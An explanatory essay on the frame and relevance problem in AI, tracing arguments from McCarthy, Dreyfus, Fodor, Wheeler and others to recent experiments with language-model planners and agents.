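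The designer of the household robot could use the same kind of rule for moving between rooms. Someone who later thought of locked doors could add a rule that a locked door prevents entry, without rewriting the action. If the robot's memory then recorded that the kitchen was locked, the program would no longer conclude that the robot could get in. But if nobody has written a rule about dogs, the program assumes that no dog is in the way. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

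He illustrates this with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can describe each state with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and 11 crossings are enough to get from 331 to 000.

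McCarthy imagines someone who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that there is no bridge, the person suggests a helicopter, and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle doesn't mention these possibilities, but it doesn't rule them out either. The three numbers do exclude them, so someone had to decide that they didn't matter before the program could start searching among 32 states.

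Circumscription reproduces this decision by assuming that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and common knowledge. Everyone accepts this convention in a puzzle, but McCarthy notes that it would be only a hypothesis for someone standing beside a real river, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

McCarthy argues against handling the bridge and the sea monster by giving them low probabilities, because people settle on the normal interpretation before these possibilities occur to them. A program can assign a probability only to a possibility it has already listed, so it would still need a way to decide what to list.

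### A rule for every context

The facts that matter also depend on what the robot is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled from the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

A designer could write a separate list of relevant facts for each context. Marvin Minsky proposed something like this, with descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), Hubert Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, so it needs a rule about which features indicate one. A cake and balloons might indicate a party, but not in a shop window, so the program also needs a rule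 for recognising shops. Dreyfus concluded that any program built this way would face an endless regress of such rules.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an earlier version of the argument, about a program that interprets pictures. To recognise two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which requires identifying the scene as one where faces occur. It must also have recognised the scene as social rather than meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds.

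The argument assumes that the program starts with features that mean nothing by themselves and needs a rule to interpret them. Wheeler describes a mechanism that works differently. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, and she turns that way. In Barbara Webb's robot model of the cricket, the female follows only the right song because two nerve cells between her ears and legs are tuned to its rhythm, so other rhythms fail to produce the right movements. The cricket needs no rule for recognising the context, because her nervous system responds properly only in the context for which it evolved.

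So the regress can end, but the cricket's mechanism is useless for anything except finding a mate. Wheeler therefore divides the relevance problem, which he calls the frame problem, into two:

- The *intra-context* problem is how a machine can act appropriately and flexibly within one context.
- The *inter-context* problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

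Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms may solve the intra-context problem, but finds it mysterious how any collection of them could solve the inter-context problem. One of his examples is a robot that steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. For this task, the robot only needs to record an obstacle as a direction to avoid, and it stores nothing about the obstacle's shape or absolute position. But if its owner asked it to bring back the red box it had just avoided, it would have no record of any box.

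Dreyfus makes a similar criticism of the insect-like robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT. The robots rely on their sensors instead of a stored description of the world, which could go out of date. But they respond only to the fixed features their sensors can pick up, so the designer has still decided what is relevant.

For the inter-context problem, Wheeler suggests networks whose parts continually change what the other parts do. He acknowledges that the evidence is "far from decisive". The networks he describes had performed only simple tasks, such as finding a target or telling two things apart.

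### Fridgeons

Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, about the designer's choice of predicates. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes a vast number of facts. The common-sense law of inertia is the assumption that an action leaves most facts unchanged, but whether this is true depends on which predicates the designer chooses.

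The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a logician can easily write a short formula for what the switch does to fridgeons, but that it is difficult to justify leaving such predicates out. It compares this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain time and blue after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

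Sensible predicates can cause the same trouble. Suppose the household robot is in the study with 40 books, the cup is in the kitchen, and the designer adds a predicate with-robot(x), which is true of anything in the same room as the robot. In the original vocabulary, moving to the kitchen changes two facts, because robot-at(study) becomes false and robot-at(kitchen) becomes true. The new predicate raises the total to 43, because with-robot also becomes false of the 40 books and true of the cup. A program that assumed with-robot persisted by default would wrongly infer that the books were now in the kitchen too.

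The designer can avoid this by defining with-robot in terms of positions, so that the program stores only the positions and works out the rest. Nothing in the domain file shows that positions are the right facts to treat as basic. The designer knows this from experience of houses, where books usually stay where people leave them.

That is enough justification for someone building a household robot. Fodor's objection is more serious for a program that has to extend its own vocabulary, because the program needs a reason to add "wet" and not "fridgeon". Sperber and Wilson (1996) report in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* that Fodor described the frame problem as the problem of formalising the distinction between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones".

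A language model may be able to make such choices without a formal definition. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o to simplify a detailed domain to suit a given purpose, for example by dropping the view from a hotel room, combining "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into "book accommodation", or replacing entering a username and password with "log in". The model made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail. It made more when it had to combine actions, and it handled actions better than the fluents that went with them. In these tests, people supplied both the purpose and a complete domain, so the model did not have to discover that anything was missing.

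### What designers can reply

One reply is that many useful tasks are closed enough. Chess is completely closed, and assumptions that are slightly false can still be useful elsewhere. A theorem that Juba states shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that a conclusion follows logically from k premises, and that premise i is false in at most a fraction εᵢ of cases. Then the conclusion is false in at most this fraction of cases:

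```
ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + εₖ
```

A domain that is closed enough for a short plan may not be closed enough for a long one, because each step relies on the assumption that nothing unlisted will interfere. If that assumption holds 99% of the time at each step, a four-step plan works at least 96% of the time. A 100-step plan has no guaranteed success rate above zero, and it works only about 37% of the time if the failures are independent.

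The theorem also requires all the cases to come from the same distribution. A robot's record in one house may be a poor guide to how well it will do in another, where the doors lock automatically. Wheeler's distinction applies here too, since reliability within one context doesn't carry over to the next.

MYCIN's task was closed enough only because a physician was there. In the discussion printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, McCarthy says that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it isn't clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. A physician would presumably know that the cholera patient's diarrhoea needed treatment too. A listener suggests that the patient is safe only if at least two of the three (program, physician and patient) have common sense. On this version of the reply, somebody outside the program has to handle whatever the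 domain leaves out.

Designers can also reply to Dreyfus that the regress of contexts will stop in practice, as it does in the cricket. This is a good answer to the claim that no mechanism could ever respond to relevant features. But it works only if evolution, training or a designer has already fitted the mechanism to its surroundings. The mechanism has no way to detect when it no longer fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that classical AI's successes were all in narrow domains, where the potentially relevant facts were fixed and known in advance.

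McDermott replies that people overlook things too, which means giving up the aim of never missing anything relevant. That seems reasonable, since nobody demands it of people. But people often recover from their mistakes. Someone who finds the kitchen locked looks for a key or asks who has it. McCarthy complained that expert systems like MYCIN were "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually unable to recognise their own limitations. A fair comparison of people and planners would therefore count how often each makes mistakes and how often each notices and recovers from them. Whether an agent can set a sensible limit on what it considers is a separate question.

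### A missing fact and a missing concept

Recovery depends on whether the planner is missing a fact or a concept. A *missing fact* is one that the planner can express in its vocabulary but hasn't included in its description of the current situation. If its vocabulary can't express the fact, the planner has a *missing concept*.

Suppose the household domain has a predicate locked(?room) and allows the robot to move only into rooms that aren't locked. Somebody has locked the kitchen, but the problem file doesn't mention it. The robot plans the usual four steps and finds that the door won't open. If it has a sensor for this and a rule for interpreting the result, it can add locked(kitchen) to its state and plan again. The new plan might begin with fetching the key, if the domain has an action for that.

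Now take away the predicate. The robot still fails to open the door, but the state it records is exactly the same as before:

{robot-at(study), at(cup, kitchen), hand-empty}.

A deterministic planner given the same state, actions and goal returns the same plan, so the robot keeps going back to the door and never asks for the key.

Learning from experience has the same limit. McCarthy describes a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that learned the best values for a set of numerical parameters. Some kinds of good play depended on recognising a certain strategic situation and didn't correspond to any setting of those parameters, so the program could not have learned them by playing more games. McCarthy concludes that a program can learn a change in its behaviour only if it can represent that change.

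Observation can provide evidence that a concept is missing. Suppose the robot crosses the kitchen safely on Thursday and falls over on Friday, though its records show the same state and action on both days. In a classical domain, an action has exactly one outcome in a given state, so the domain can't account for both records. Either chance affects the action or the description has left something out. The records don't show what it might have left out, since "the floor is wet", "it is Friday" and "the fridge is on" may all match them equally well.

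A person would suggest the wet floor straight away. A language model might too, because people have written a lot about slipping on wet floors. The concept would then come from outside the domain, and the robot's observations would only help to check it.

### Experiments with unfamiliar objects and rules

Recent systems combine planning with language models for this purpose. *EvoPlan* (2026) includes a test in which the words used in the goals don't always match those in the action descriptions. The tasks are household errands in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, where the agent must also explore to find the objects it needs. Fast Downward, the widely used planner from the pruning experiments, solved all 59 tasks whose goal predicates appeared in the action descriptions but none of the 75 heating, cleaning and cooling tasks whose goal predicates were missing from them, a success rate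 of 44%.

Whether or not the vocabularies matched, the EvoPlan system solved between 97% and 98.5% of the 134 tasks, depending on which of three language models it used. The novelty was mild, because the domain could already describe the required changes in different words and the language model only had to recognise a synonym. The test shows how completely a conventional planner fails when a word is missing, even if the corresponding action is available.

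*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder kind of novelty. Its system, also called SCOPE, uses GPT-4o to turn images of a simulated home into a PDDL problem file and to propose a plan. A program checks that the plan is valid according to this description, and the agent then carries it out. If a valid plan fails in the simulator, something in the description must be wrong or missing. For example, the agent may have to try picking up an object to find out that it can't. SCOPE then updates the description and the plan. It also stores which predicates tend to be missing and which actions tend to reveal this, for use in later tasks.

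Zhan and colleagues compared SCOPE with three other systems in three settings. In the static setting, only the agent's actions changed anything. In the dynamic setting, other things changed during a task. In the open-ended setting, the agent faced a series of tasks, and the researchers introduced new uses for objects and new dependencies between states as it went along. These are the percentages of tasks completed in the simpler homes of a simulator called VirtualHome:

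| System | What produces the plan | Static | Dynamic | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VILA | Language model | 55.4% | 52.3% | 47.8% |
| ISR-LLM | Language model | 65.8% | 61.7% | 58.1% |
| NESYC | Classical planner | 90.1% | 77.8% | 56.3% |
| SCOPE | Language model | 88.2% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

NESYC did best when nothing unexpected happened, but its success rate fell by 33.8 percentage points in the open-ended setting, where it finished slightly behind ISR-LLM. SCOPE's success rate fell by only 0.6 points. All four systems used GPT-4o, so differences between language models don't explain the result. But SCOPE differs from NESYC in several ways, including its memory and how it produces plans, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

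The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In this table, SCOPE is 31.3 points ahead of NESYC in the open-ended setting, but the introduction to *SCOPE* gives an average increase of 11.3% across all the open-ended tasks. Either SCOPE's lead is larger than average in these homes or one of the figures is wrong.

Many of SCOPE's additions to its description are missing facts, such as an object it hadn't detected or a relation it had misjudged. Sometimes it adds a missing predicate, which is closer to a missing concept. But the simulator depicts ordinary homes, so the added dependencies were probably new to the planning description but not to GPT-4o. The experiment doesn't show how SCOPE would handle something that was also new to GPT-4o.

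Another approach is to have a language model write the action descriptions. *PSALM-V* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 never produced a valid domain file when inferring one without further feedback. Newer models may do better. The PSALM-V system recovered the domain by repeatedly trying actions and revising the file based on the results.

PSALM-V uses both the observation that an action failed and predicted error messages that suggest why. Without the messages, its F1 score in ALFRED, a household simulator, fell from 91 to 64. F1 measures accuracy by combining how much of the correct answer a system finds with how much of its own answer is correct. Observing that a door didn't open leaves many possible preconditions, while the message "the door is locked" identifies one. A language model can supply this kind of information, but a sensor cannot.

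### Signs that a task is not closed

A designer can look for evidence that a domain leaves out something important before the omission does much harm. The clearest sign, as in the wet-floor example, is that the same action has different results on different days in what the planner records as the same state. A program can search the planner's logs for such pairs. Some will be due to chance, such as a gripper that occasionally drops things, but if the failures cluster in one room or on one day of the week, the description probably lacks a predicate.

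People's requests can also show whether a task is open-ended. The 75 ALFWorld tasks that Fast Downward could not solve were easy to identify before planning because their goals contained words missing from the action descriptions. Likewise, a hospital that kept asking MYCIN when patients could go home would have been asking for something outside MYCIN's vocabulary. The designer can add the missing words if such requests are rare and of the same few kinds, but if new kinds keep arriving, the task is open-ended.

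The designer can measure this by recording the cause of every failure. Suppose the robot has failed on 200 errands, and 30 of those failures had causes seen only once. The chance that the next failure will have a new cause is then about 30/200, or 15%, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. In a closed task, this figure falls towards zero as the designer learns all the causes. If it is still 15% after another 1,000 failures, adding preconditions one at a time isn't closing the domain. The estimate assumes the robot keeps doing the same sort of work, so the designer has to start again when the robot moves to a new house.

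Failures that nobody records do not affect the estimate. A physician who read MYCIN's advice about cholera and also gave the patient fluids would have prevented the harm, and the program's records would have shown a successful treatment. Designers therefore need to examine what people add to a plan or quietly correct before they carry it out. They can also enter a case from just outside the intended domain, as McCarthy did with MYCIN, to see whether the program rejects it or returns a confident answer.

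## Can an agent decide for itself what is relevant?

If a robot could work out for itself that wet floors matter, its designer would not have to anticipate them. But to judge that a fact is irrelevant, the robot apparently has to examine it, which takes the time that ignoring it was supposed to save. The robot also has to decide how long to keep looking, and deciding that well takes time too.

In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) gives the two difficulties separate names. The *problem of turning stones* is how to know which stones to leave unturned without turning them. *Hamlet's problem*, a name from Fodor, is how to tell when to stop thinking and act.

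An agent can have trouble deciding which facts are relevant without having trouble deciding when to stop searching, and vice versa. A robot that searches its memory for exactly one second knows when to stop, but may spend the whole second on the colour of the kitchen walls. If a robot instead has a perfect list of relevant facts, it won't check irrelevant ones, but it must still decide whether to check the tenth fact or set off.

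Each problem leads to a regress. To skip irrelevant facts, the robot needs a rule about relevance, and it must search through rules irrelevant to the errand to find the right one. To stop at the best moment, it must calculate whether another second of thought is worthwhile, then whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on.

Loui gives an example in which the stopping point determines the decision. Someone is choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and renting an economy car, which is worth 2 units to them. There is a 40% chance that their department will pay for the Alfa. Taking into account only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 units if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't:

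0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

This is more than 2, so they should rent the Alfa. Then they remember that the head of department will disapprove, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4:

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8

Now they should rent the economy car. Thinking about their friends' reactions might reverse the decision again, and they cannot tell from either calculation whether such a consideration exists.

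Loui ends both regresses by not requiring the agent to make the best decision. An agent may reason about how long to reason, but at some level "one has to take one's chances". Most irrelevant facts never come up, because a good search strategy doesn't lead to them. Someone works out the good strategies "off-line", before the agent faces the problem. This doesn't explain where a good strategy comes from. Ludwig and Schneider regard the relevance problem as an empirical puzzle and see no reason in principle why researchers couldn't solve it.

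### Stopping when the answer is good enough

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and an economist, proposed that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. He called this *satisficing*. It gives a simple stopping rule:

```
set an aspiration level
examine the options one at a time
stop at the first option that reaches the level
```

Suppose the robot needs a bowl that holds at least 300 millilitres of soup, and the bowls in the cupboard hold 200, 250, 350 and 500. It takes the third and never examines the fourth. If it needed a bowl that held at least 600, it would examine all four and find none large enough.

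The rule works well here because the robot can measure each bowl, but it works less well for deciding whether a plan has overlooked something. Suppose the robot stops looking for obstacles once it estimates that its plan has at least a 95% chance of success. It finds that the door is unlocked and the battery is charged, and estimates a 97% chance. It then sets off and slips on the wet floor. The estimate was high partly because the robot hadn't considered the floor.

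Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, objects that satisficing doesn't explain how an agent sets its aspiration level or recognises that it has reached that level. Chow distinguishes between limiting how much an agent considers and ensuring that it mostly considers the right things. Any stopping rule can limit how much an agent considers, as could picking ten facts at random, but we still need to explain why people so often consider the right things.

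Fodor objects that an agent with many heuristics, or rules of thumb, needs another heuristic to choose among them, and so on without end. Chow finds this unconvincing, because a few features of a problem might trigger a heuristic directly, or the agent might simply be built to follow it. The heuristic would sometimes misfire, but the agent would not need an endless series of heuristics to choose it.

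Wheeler presents a more difficult dilemma. If the agent has to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, that judgement depends on the context, so the relevance problem returns. If it uses the shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it ignores will be irrelevant.

A heuristic can still work well if somebody has fitted it to its surroundings. Chow says heuristics succeed in computer programs because the programmers had already worked out which information matters for which tasks. Psychologists have also found simple heuristics that work well for people, but according to Chow these work best for choosing between two options that the person knows little about, and most everyday decisions are not like that.

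### Weighing effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson try to explain both where an agent should look and when it should stop. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it affects the agent's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process.

They give the example of a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. A ticket holder might learn one of three things:

- You have won $500.
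- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Exactly one of these two statements is true: "the square root of 2207 is not 49" and "you have not won $500".

The first message is more relevant than the second because it gives the ticket holder more information for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than the third, which leads to the same conclusion but takes more effort to work out. Since 49² is 2401, the part of the third message about the square root is true, so the other part must be false and the ticket has won $500.

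An agent can't calculate this balance for every fact it knows, because the calculation would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it should begin with whatever is easiest to notice and process it together with whatever comes most readily to mind. This is useful only because attention and memory don't work at random. Evolution and learning have made people notice moving objects and sudden noises, which are more likely than average to matter, and seeing a snake brings beliefs about snakes to mind.

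Their answer to Hamlet's problem is that several trains of thought compete for the same mental resources. Each has a short grace period, after which those that produce growing effects get more effort and the others fade. The mind needs only a rough sensitivity to these changes and doesn't have to calculate any numbers. The following numbers are invented to show how it could work for the robot:

| Train of thought | New useful conclusions at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
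| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where in the kitchen the cup might be | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| What the cup cost | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What day it is | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a grace period of two steps, the robot correctly stops considering the price of the cup. It also stops considering the day of the week, one step before it would have retrieved the fact that somebody mops on Fridays. Sperber and Wilson accept that their method would end some thoughts "with great hidden potential" too early. They think people also abandon such thoughts too early, and that this is why an individual's chance of making a scientific discovery is so small.

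The theory also implies that an agent has reason to ignore Fodor's fridgeons, because nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is one. The conclusion that some food is refrigerated is worth more effort, since it implies that the food will keep longer.

Chiappe and Kukla (1996), in *Context selection and the frame problem*, argue that relevance theory does not solve Fodor's problem. One of their objections, as Sperber and Wilson report it, concerns the assumption that memory stores related facts in chunks. If the theory doesn't specify what each chunk contains, its defenders can choose the contents afterwards to fit whatever a person thought of. Sperber and Wilson admit they have no theory of memory, but reply that their explanations of particular cases imply that certain facts come to mind together, which psychologists can test.

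Sperber and Wilson also agree that they haven't solved Fodor's problem, but they doubt that he stated it well. He asks how people manage to use all the relevant evidence they have, and they answer that people don't. For example, someone planning dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and has praised a restaurant known for its osso buco, a veal dish, and so decides to cook that, but forgets her remark that good veal can no longer be bought.

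This is a reasonable defence of a theory about people, but it is less helpful to someone building a robot. Evolution and learning have already adjusted people's attention and memory. Without that adjustment, what comes to mind most easily may be useless. Ludwig and Schneider give the example that cold weather might remind someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because it was cold when they first heard it.

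### Letting specialists compete

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) question the assumption that a single process must find the relevant facts by going through them one at a time. They propose an architecture in which many specialist processes work at once and compete to put information into a shared *global workspace*, and the system broadcasts the winning information to all of them. Baars developed the idea as a theory of consciousness, in which people are conscious only of information the brain broadcasts this way.

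Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. A serial process would check whether the blot looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on through everything the person has ever seen. In a global workspace, a process that detects elephant shapes is always running. A suitable blot activates it strongly, and its result wins the competition for the workspace and is sent to every other specialist process.

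For the household robot, suppose the workspace contains "fetch the cup from the kitchen". One cycle would go like this:

1. All the specialists receive the current content and work on it at the same time.
2. Each specialist gives its own result a score for relevance.
3. The result with the highest score enters the workspace.
4. The system broadcasts that result, and the next cycle begins.

| Specialist | Score in cycle 1 | Score in cycle 2 |
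| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor monitor | 0.8 (the tiles are shiny) | 0.3 |
| Route planner | 0.6 (the direct route) | 0.9 (a route that avoids the tiles) |
| Cup finder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Battery monitor | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The floor monitor wins the first cycle, so the route planner receives the information that the floor may be wet. The planner then finds a different route and wins the second cycle, and no central process has had to select the floor as something to check.

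Shanahan and Baars mention this method, in which specialists score themselves and the highest score takes all, as one of several possibilities. The main difficulty lies in the scoring. The floor monitor wins only because something has set its scores sensibly. If the battery monitor always gave itself 0.95, the robot would never consider anything else. A specialist in cleaning schedules would have to give itself a high score on receiving the word "kitchen", which it could do only if it had already connected trips to the kitchen with mopping. Each specialist therefore faces a small relevance problem, and somebody has to put all their scores on a common scale.

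The proposal does better on speed. Shanahan and Baars examine computer models of analogy, which Fodor considered the purest case of a process that may need any piece of knowledge. One model, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), scores memories with a quick, crude comparison, then compares the few most promising ones carefully. Because the crude comparisons don't depend on each other, a computer with enough processors can do them all at once. It could then find the highest of a million scores in about 20 rounds of comparing pairs. For another model, ARCS, the worst-case time on an ordinary computer grows with the square of the number of memories. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that ARCS gives their argument only modest support.

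The architecture checks many pieces of information for relevance at once, which requires a lot of hardware. It doesn't settle Hamlet's problem, because nothing in the cycle determines when the robot should stop broadcasting and move.

Brain imaging provides some evidence that conscious information is broadcast widely. In one study, words that people saw consciously activated widespread areas of the brain, while the same words, hidden from awareness by another image, activated only visual word areas. This doesn't show that the most relevant information is selected for broadcast. Shanahan (2006) later applied the architecture to robotics, using it for deliberation and not for quick reactions to new situations.

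### Following causes backwards

In *The Causal Frame Problem*, Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) narrow the question so that they can prove something. They assume that an agent stores its knowledge as a network of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and ask how much of that network it must consult to answer a question.

In one method, the agent begins with the variable it wants to know about, retrieves that variable's direct causes, then their causes, and works out what it can at every stage. It doesn't try to find everything relevant before it starts reasoning, because the relevant part may be too large, or even infinite.

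To make this possible, each variable has a *potential level*, a number that represents its place in time. A variable with no causes in the network has the level T₀, the beginning of time for the agent. Every other variable has a higher level than its direct causes, and the difference between its level and that of its latest direct cause is the time the effect takes to appear.

Suppose that someone has mopped the kitchen, and the robot wants to know how likely it is to break the cup. This is the relevant part of its network, with invented levels and probabilities:

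```
mopped (0)  →  wet floor (1)  →  robot slips (5)  →  cup breaks (6)

P(wet | mopped)  = 0.75
P(slips | wet)   = 0.5      P(slips | dry)          = 0.1
P(breaks | slips) = 0.8     P(breaks | doesn't slip) = 0
```

The robot goes back one step, from the breaking to the slip. It hasn't yet retrieved anything that connects slipping with mopping, but mopping has a lower level than slipping, so it can't be an effect of the slip. So once the robot knows whether it will slip, it learns nothing more about the cup from the mopping. The answer must be a weighted average of 0 and 0.8, so it lies between them.

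The levels matter because people also mop up after accidents. If the mopping came after the slip, it could be a sign that the cup had broken, and these bounds might be wrong.

Going back another step, to the wet floor, gives narrower bounds. The chance of breaking the cup is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if the floor is wet and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it is dry, so the answer lies between 0.08 and 0.40. The third step reaches the mopping and gives the exact answer:

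0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.32

If the robot only needs to know whether the risk is below 50%, it can stop after the second step. It never looks at the effects of breaking the cup, such as having to sweep the floor, or at anything unconnected to these variables.

Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos prove that such bounds hold in general. Let O be what the agent asks about and E the evidence it already has. The agent goes back past the earliest variable in O, and S is the set of variables where it stops, leaving out any that are already in E. Then

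```
min P(O | S, E)  ≤  P(O | E)  ≤  max P(O | S, E)
```

where the minimum and maximum are over all possible values of S. The agent can calculate both bounds from the part of the network it has retrieved, and going further back never makes them wider.

They apply this to an infinitely long history. Suppose a room has a 90% chance of staying occupied or staying empty from one hour to the next, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time has reported "occupied" in every past hour. After one step back, the probability that someone will be in the room next hour is between 0.10 and 0.90. After two steps it is between about 0.35 and 0.88, and after three between 0.64 and 0.87. Three steps are enough to show that the room will probably be occupied, although every past hour is relevant.

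This is a precise answer to Hamlet's problem for an agent that knows how accurate its conclusion has to be. If the agent doesn't know, something still has to decide how far back to go, and Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos leave that choice to the reasoner "at the meta-level". The method can also require a lot of computation, because one step back retrieves all the direct causes of a variable. With 30 true-or-false causes, there may be over a billion combinations to compare.

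The more serious limitation is that the bounds are correct only if the network is correct. If the network has no arrow from a wet floor to slipping, the robot will calculate a risk that is precise but much too low. The method selects from causal connections that a person or a learning process has already found.

### Responding without selecting

Dreyfus and Wheeler think all such proposals are wrong to begin with a store of facts and then ask how an agent selects from it. Dreyfus drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that people ordinarily encounter things as already useful or troublesome for what they are doing. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture perceives a damaged tyre, rather than perceiving a lump of rubber of a certain mass and then working out that it matters. According to Dreyfus, having a skill means entering a situation ready for what normally happens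 in it.

As Wheeler points out, this describes skilled people without explaining how a machine could be like them. One possible mechanism comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change over time. A simple example is a circuit whose activity x changes at the rate

```
dx/dt = x − x³
```

Suppose the robot steps forward if x is positive and back if x is negative. If a glimpse of something pushes x to 0.1, the rate of change is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so x grows until it reaches 1, where the rate is zero. If the glimpse pushes x to −0.1, x falls to −1. The values 1 and −1 are *attractors*, states the system moves towards by itself. The robot responds to the glimpse without looking anything up. If experience changes the equation, the attractors move, and the same glimpse may lead to a different response.

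Dreyfus finds a much richer version of this in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus was impressed that Freeman's system retains from the past "a repertoire of attractors", which classify possible responses, rather than stored descriptions. To cope with new contexts, Wheeler himself suggests a system in which each part continually influences many others and is influenced by them, so that no part has a fixed job.

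The machines that Wheeler describes are much simpler. One is the light-seeking robot from the previous section, whose visual system is partly modelled on a fly's eye. It detects only movement, so it is blind when it stands still. As it moves, it uses the apparent motion of nearby objects to make a temporary map of the directions in which obstacles lie. It then chooses the obstacle-free heading closest to the direction of the light, moves again and makes a new map. Wheeler accepts these maps as representations, while Dreyfus wants to do without representations altogether.

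This works for steering but helps little with unusual problems, where people do seem to stop and think. Dreyfus says our familiarity with how things behave lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he doesn't explain how we figure it out, which is the question all the other proposals try to answer.

### Where the designer's choice goes

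A robot that uses one of these methods no longer needs a designer to list the relevant facts, but something else must be right in advance. Suppose a dog is asleep in the corridor:

| Proposal | What must be right in advance | Why the robot might trip over the dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisficing | The aspiration level and the order of search | It was confident enough before it considered the corridor |
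| Effect and effort | What the robot notices and remembers easily | A dog that lies still attracts little attention |
| Global workspace | The specialists and their scores | No specialist gives a sleeping dog a high score |
| Causal network | The variables, arrows and probabilities | No arrow leads from the dog to a fall |
| Dynamical system | The training history or wiring | It learned to move around in houses without dogs |

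None of the proposals removes the designer's choice entirely, but changing what the designer has to choose can still be a large improvement. For example, a designer who creates a score for "large object in the way" doesn't have to think of dogs, as someone writing a list would, because the score applies to dogs, suitcases and anything else of that size. A designer who trains a network may only need to supply enough varied examples.

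Miracchi argues in *Updating the Frame Problem* that a computer can respond only to formal features that stand in for meaning, and that this makes AI systems "brittle, inflexible, and highly specialized". That description no longer fits the best language models, which can plan in several domains even when random strings replace the meaningful names. A formal substitute for relevance can evidently work across many tasks, although people still chose the training data and method.

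An agent that learns from its own errands partly decides for itself what is relevant. After tripping once, the robot could raise the score of low objects in corridors or add an arrow to its causal network, without any designer having decided that dogs matter. However, its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Anyone can read a list of ten permitted facts, but a trained robot's owner may have to put things in a corridor and watch to find out what it will notice.

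## What happens when language-model agents are given more or less information?

A language model doesn't face the frame problem in its logical form. If someone tells it that a robot has carried a red cup to the study and asks what colour the cup is now, it can answer "red" without a frame axiom stating that carrying a cup doesn't change its colour, because it doesn't deduce the answer from premises. Its training text described many objects that kept their colour when people moved them. Nobody has to list everything an action leaves unchanged, though the model can still be wrong about what the action changes.

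Language-model agents still face the relevance problem. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a language model as a function that turns one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) into another. The model brings the same training to every errand, so anything particular to today's errand has to be in its *context*, the text it receives as input. If the context doesn't mention whether the kitchen is locked, the model receives the same text either way and can't tell which is true.

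In an agent, a program called the *harness* assembles this text. It runs the tools the model calls, such as a web search, and sends the model its instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages and the results so far. The text must fit into the model's *context window*, the longest input it accepts, so on a long task the harness may have to leave something out. Some harnesses also withhold text for security, for example by having the agent plan before it reads untrusted messages. The harness therefore restricts the model much as a designer's domain restricts a planner.

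### Ten facts about a city

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 models a task based on the frame problem. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts about the city, including that mimosas are in bloom in a park, a car has broken down on the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and trains are late. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near a café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the late trains relevant.

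Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine were small open models, one a compressed version of another, and none averaged more than 28. Six of them scored 10 or less, often because they produced no usable answer.

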